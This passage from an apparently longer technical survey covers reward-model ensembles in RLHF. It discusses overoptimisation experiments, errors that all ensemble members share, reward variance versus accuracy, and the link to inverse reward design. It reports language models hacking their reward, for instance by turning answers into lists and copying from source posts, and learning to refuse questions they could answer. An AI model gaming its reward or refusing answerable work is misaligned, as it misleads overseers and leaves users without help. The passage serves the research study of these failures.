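Taking the minimum also requires the models to share a zero point. Bradley–Terry training depends only on differences between scores, so a model could add 10 to its score for every answer to a prompt without changing any predicted preference. Its score would then never be the lowest. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by adding a term to the training objective that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. The cautious planner in inverse reward design (IRD) needs a reference point for the same reason.

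Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules are related. They imagine an adversary who can shift weight towards the models with the lowest scores but pays τ for each unit of KL divergence from equal weights. The worst the adversary can do is

−τ × log(average of e^(−r/τ) over the models).

As τ grows, this approaches the mean, and as τ shrinks to zero, it approaches the minimum. For bell-shaped scores, it equals the mean minus 1/(2τ) times the variance. With τ = 1, the exact formula gives the off-topic answer a score of 0.3, but the bell-curve version gives −0.5 because the models' scores are far from bell-shaped. This second figure is lower than all three models' scores, so no weighted average of them could produce it.

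The variance is also hard to estimate from a few models. With five models, the typical error is about 71% of the variance, according to Hahami and colleagues. They still recommend the variance rule as a default for small ensembles, because the finer details of the distribution are even harder to estimate. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't test this advice.

### What ensembles gained in experiments

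Coste and colleagues used the same kind of set-up as Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 1.3 billion parameters and ensembles of five. The ensemble members had the same pretraining and data, and differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. Because human annotators often disagree, the researchers also ran a version with 25% of the labels flipped.

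With best-of-n sampling and 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single model by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. Taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalising its variance led to no overoptimisation up to n = 12,500. Taking the mean did lead to overoptimisation with noisy labels, as one would expect if single models sometimes make large errors.

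In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) to prevent it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score.

Coste and colleagues conclude that cautious ensembles practically eliminate overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling. This is easier with their labels than with human ones, because they flip labels at random, which doesn't favour any particular kind of answer. Human annotators may all prefer longer answers, for example.

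Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. The third task was to write summaries consistent with a source document. They also varied the ensembles more by pretraining five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuning each one five times. This gave 25 reward models per task at each size.

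The reward models had similar accuracy on familiar data. On the Reddit task, the largest ones ranked about 71% of held-out pairs correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time. The preference data constrained the scores of familiar answers much more than those of the unusual answers that optimisation finds.

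Differences in pretraining also made the ensembles more useful. An even larger reward model judged how often the best-of-n summary beat one from the unoptimised language model:

| Proxy, at the largest size | Win rate on Reddit summaries |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five models with the same pretraining (mean) | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining (mean) | 90% |

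In these experiments the mean usually matched or nearly matched the cautious rules, and the minimum was generally worse. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from averaging out individual errors rather than from penalising disagreement. The cautious rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models on the Reddit task. They may matter most when the individual reward models are weak or when the labels are noisy, as in the experiments of Coste and colleagues.

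Reinforcement learning still led to reward hacking, though less often with the more varied ensembles. A separate language model that was not trained on the preference data detected more hacking than the large reward model, which was trained on the same data as the proxies and probably shared some of their faults.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for errors like the neat list in the table. In the assistant task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble, about half of the language model's answers were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. The longest sequence of characters that appeared in the same order in both the summary and the post, with gaps allowed, also doubled. When the reward was for factual consistency,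 summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid mistakes.

The ensembles in these tests were the more varied kind, whose members had different pretraining, but they still didn't prevent the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimisation moves the language model into that region, where the reward models may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

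Adding members doesn't solve this. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for the variance of an average. If J models have errors of equal variance and an average correlation ρ, their mean is only as accurate as the mean of

J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

independent models. With ρ = 0.5, five models are worth 1.7 independent ones and a hundred are worth 1.98. No ensemble with that correlation can be worth more than 2.

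They also prove that scores alone can't reveal a shared error. In the table, the three models score the wrong list at 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9. The models could have given the same scores to an excellent answer with a true reward of 2. Only the true reward differs between the two cases, and it isn't in the data, so no calculation on the scores can tell them apart.

The evidence has to come from outside the ensemble. A stronger reward model can serve as a check, but its own mistakes look like errors shared by all the members. Afrin and Shihab show that two independent checks remove this distortion on average. They suggest pairing different mechanisms, such as a program that verifies answers exactly and a separate judge model. Two closely related language models wouldn't be independent enough.

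Other recent experiments are consistent with this. In the 2026 paper *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, a language model learned to solve school mathematics problems from the judgements of several evaluator models. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, and accuracy improved at first. Later, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, much as had happened with a single evaluator.

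Shared errors can also make scores too low. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) studies language models that serve as judges during training. When the judges wrongly give low scores to a certain kind of correct answer, the trained model learns to refuse questions it could have answered, and using a panel of judges doesn't prevent this. An uncertainty penalty doesn't help either, since it can only lower the scores further.

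*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* reports the most favourable recent figure, up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking than the methods it was compared with. Its method discounts rewards both where an ensemble's members disagree and where human annotators disagree. The benchmarks are simple decision problems and simulated robots, so the figure doesn't apply to language models.

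Some newer methods try to make better use of the members. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) scores the individual steps of a solution and gives more weight to reward models that were reliable on similar labelled examples. This should help when one member is better than the rest, but weighting cannot correct the score if every member is wrong by the same amount. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that use less compute, in which members share most of their parameters or developers average the parameters into a single model. Sharing makes common errors more likely, and averaging leaves no disagreement to measure.

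*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studies models that first learn from a fixed dataset while staying close to a reference policy, then continue learning from new answers. Conservatism in the first stage can amplify reward hacking in the second. The paper doesn't test an ensemble penalty, but it counts against assuming that more caution is always safer.

As of 2026, there is good evidence that ensembles reduce errors specific to individual reward models. None of these experiments shows an ensemble detecting an error that all its members share, and Afrin and Shihab's proof explains why disagreement alone can't detect one.

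### Why accuracy is a poor guide

Developers usually choose a reward model by its *accuracy*, the share of answer pairs that it ranks in the right order. But regret can be high even when test error is low, and accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are.

Suppose one reward model scores a good answer 0.51 and a bad one 0.50, while another scores them 1 and 0. Both rank the answers correctly, but the first gives the language model a very weak training signal. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with *reward variance*, the variance of the scores over answers that the language model is likely to write. They prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to 1 divided by the cube root of this variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this lower bound tenfold, however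 accurate the reward model is.

The researchers tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, with a separate reward model standing in for the true reward. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of the language model's own answers and answers from elsewhere, and built a sixth by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order. All the scores were on the same overall scale.

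| Reward function | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the language model's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained half on its own answers | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained only on answers from elsewhere | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |

The compressed reward was perfectly accurate but raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one proxy worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. A measure that averaged variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

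The negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful, because there were only a few reward models and one of them was an extreme case built to make the point. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell. Accuracy also matters more in best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there.

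Reward variance depends on the language model as well as on the reward model. If a reward model separates well only those answers that the language model almost never writes, the variance is low and training is slow. Razin and colleagues tried four public reward models on several language models and found that the best reward model varied from one language model to another. They also suggest that combining reward models in an ensemble may have the side benefit of making nearly identical scores less likely.

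### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) examines which errors slow or reverse the growth of the true reward.

In the simplest version of their model, reinforcement learning pushes an answer up or down in proportion to its current probability times its *advantage*, which is its reward minus the current average. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all other answers have a reward of −1. (The probabilities are invented.) The average reward is −0.62. The push on the best answer is 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, and the push on the mediocre one is 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284, over 17 times as strong.

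The language model therefore learns to give the mediocre answer nearly every time. By then the best answer is so rare that training takes a very long time to find it. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough.

Now suppose the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1. The average drops to −0.98, the mediocre answer gets a slight push downwards, and the best answer gets a push of 0.02 upwards with no competition. The error has helped. The full classification depends on the starting policy as well as on the rewards:

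| True reward of the answer | Proxy reward | Probability under the starting policy | Effect of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Higher than the best answer's | Any that isn't negligible | Harmful: can cause reward hacking |
| Low | Above average but below the best answer's | Higher than the best answer's | Harmful: can slow learning |
| Anything but the highest | Wrong, but below average | Any | Usually benign |
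| Any | Wrong | Very low | Benign for a limited amount of training |
| Above average but not the highest | Low | Higher than the best answer's | Can be beneficial |

The theory assumes a single prompt, a simple kind of policy and exact calculation of each update. Its claim about rare answers also weakens quickly with longer training, because the probability that counts as "very low" shrinks exponentially with training time. The claim depends on the method too. If an overrated answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000, best-of-10 sampling will include it about 1% of the time, but best-of-1,000 will include it about 63% of the time and then return it.

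Shang and colleagues used the classification to build an accuracy measure that ignores a wrong ranking when all the rejected answers score below the language model's average, since such errors are probably benign. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and checked which measure best predicted the gain in true reward. The new measure usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy did. But its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so even this measure is a weak basis for choosing a reward model.

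The theory also has implications for hand-written rewards. In another experiment, a language model had to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When one constraint was initially much easier for the model, giving half the reward for each could lead it to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only fully correct answers could teach it both. Shang and colleagues note that partial credit can still help when the model almost never gets everything right.

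This poses the same problem for IRD as the low crash penalties in the driving papers. A designer may withhold partial credit because of how her algorithm learns, even if she values partial success.

### Ensemble disagreement and the IRD posterior

An ensemble of reward models resembles the set of candidate rewards that an IRD agent draws from its posterior. Both indicate uncertainty only where the candidates differ, and a cautious rule, such as taking the minimum reward across candidates, works the same way on either. If every candidate omits lava or overrates lists, neither method indicates any uncertainty about that error.

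The uncertainty has different sources, however. An IRD agent is unsure about whatever the training environment left untested. Members of an ensemble disagree because they differ in their random starting weights, the order or selection of their data, and sometimes their pretraining, none of which is designed to identify untested features.

Suppose Alice fits an ensemble of linear reward models to her preferences between routes, none of which crosses lava. Her data don't affect the weight on lava, so with ordinary gradient training each model keeps the lava weight it started with. If all the models start at 0, they all assign lava no penalty. If they start at −1, 0 and 1, they disagree, but the size of the disagreement depends on the spread of the initial weights, which nobody chose with lava in mind. An IRD agent's belief about lava also comes from its prior, but the designer has to state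 that prior explicitly.

Large neural networks are harder to predict, because the parameters that score familiar answers also affect the scores of unfamiliar ones. The ensemble members may extrapolate differently, which is useful, or all in the same way, as they did with lists.

An ensemble can also be uncertain about something Alice did test. If she compared only a few routes over grass and made some mistakes, the members may disagree about grass. More comparisons of routes over grass would reduce that disagreement but provide no information about lava.

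This affects which questions are worth asking. In the flight and gridworld simulations of *Active Inverse Reward Design*, choosing questions by the posterior worked better than choosing them at random. But Afrin and Shihab cite an experiment by Gleave and Irving (2022) in which using ensembles of language reward models to choose comparisons did no better than random selection. The ensembles' estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to their actual errors.

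Developers can't replace the ensemble with IRD's posterior, because IRD needs a set of features and a record of which ones mattered in training. Nobody has such a list for everything that can make an answer good or bad. Eisenstein and colleagues instead recommend uncertainty estimates that explicitly represent an answer's distance from the preference data. Such an estimate would be closer to IRD, since it would rise for unfamiliar answers even when all the reward models agree. But it would penalise an unusually good answer as readily as an unusually bad one, so somebody would still have to judge the unfamiliar answers.
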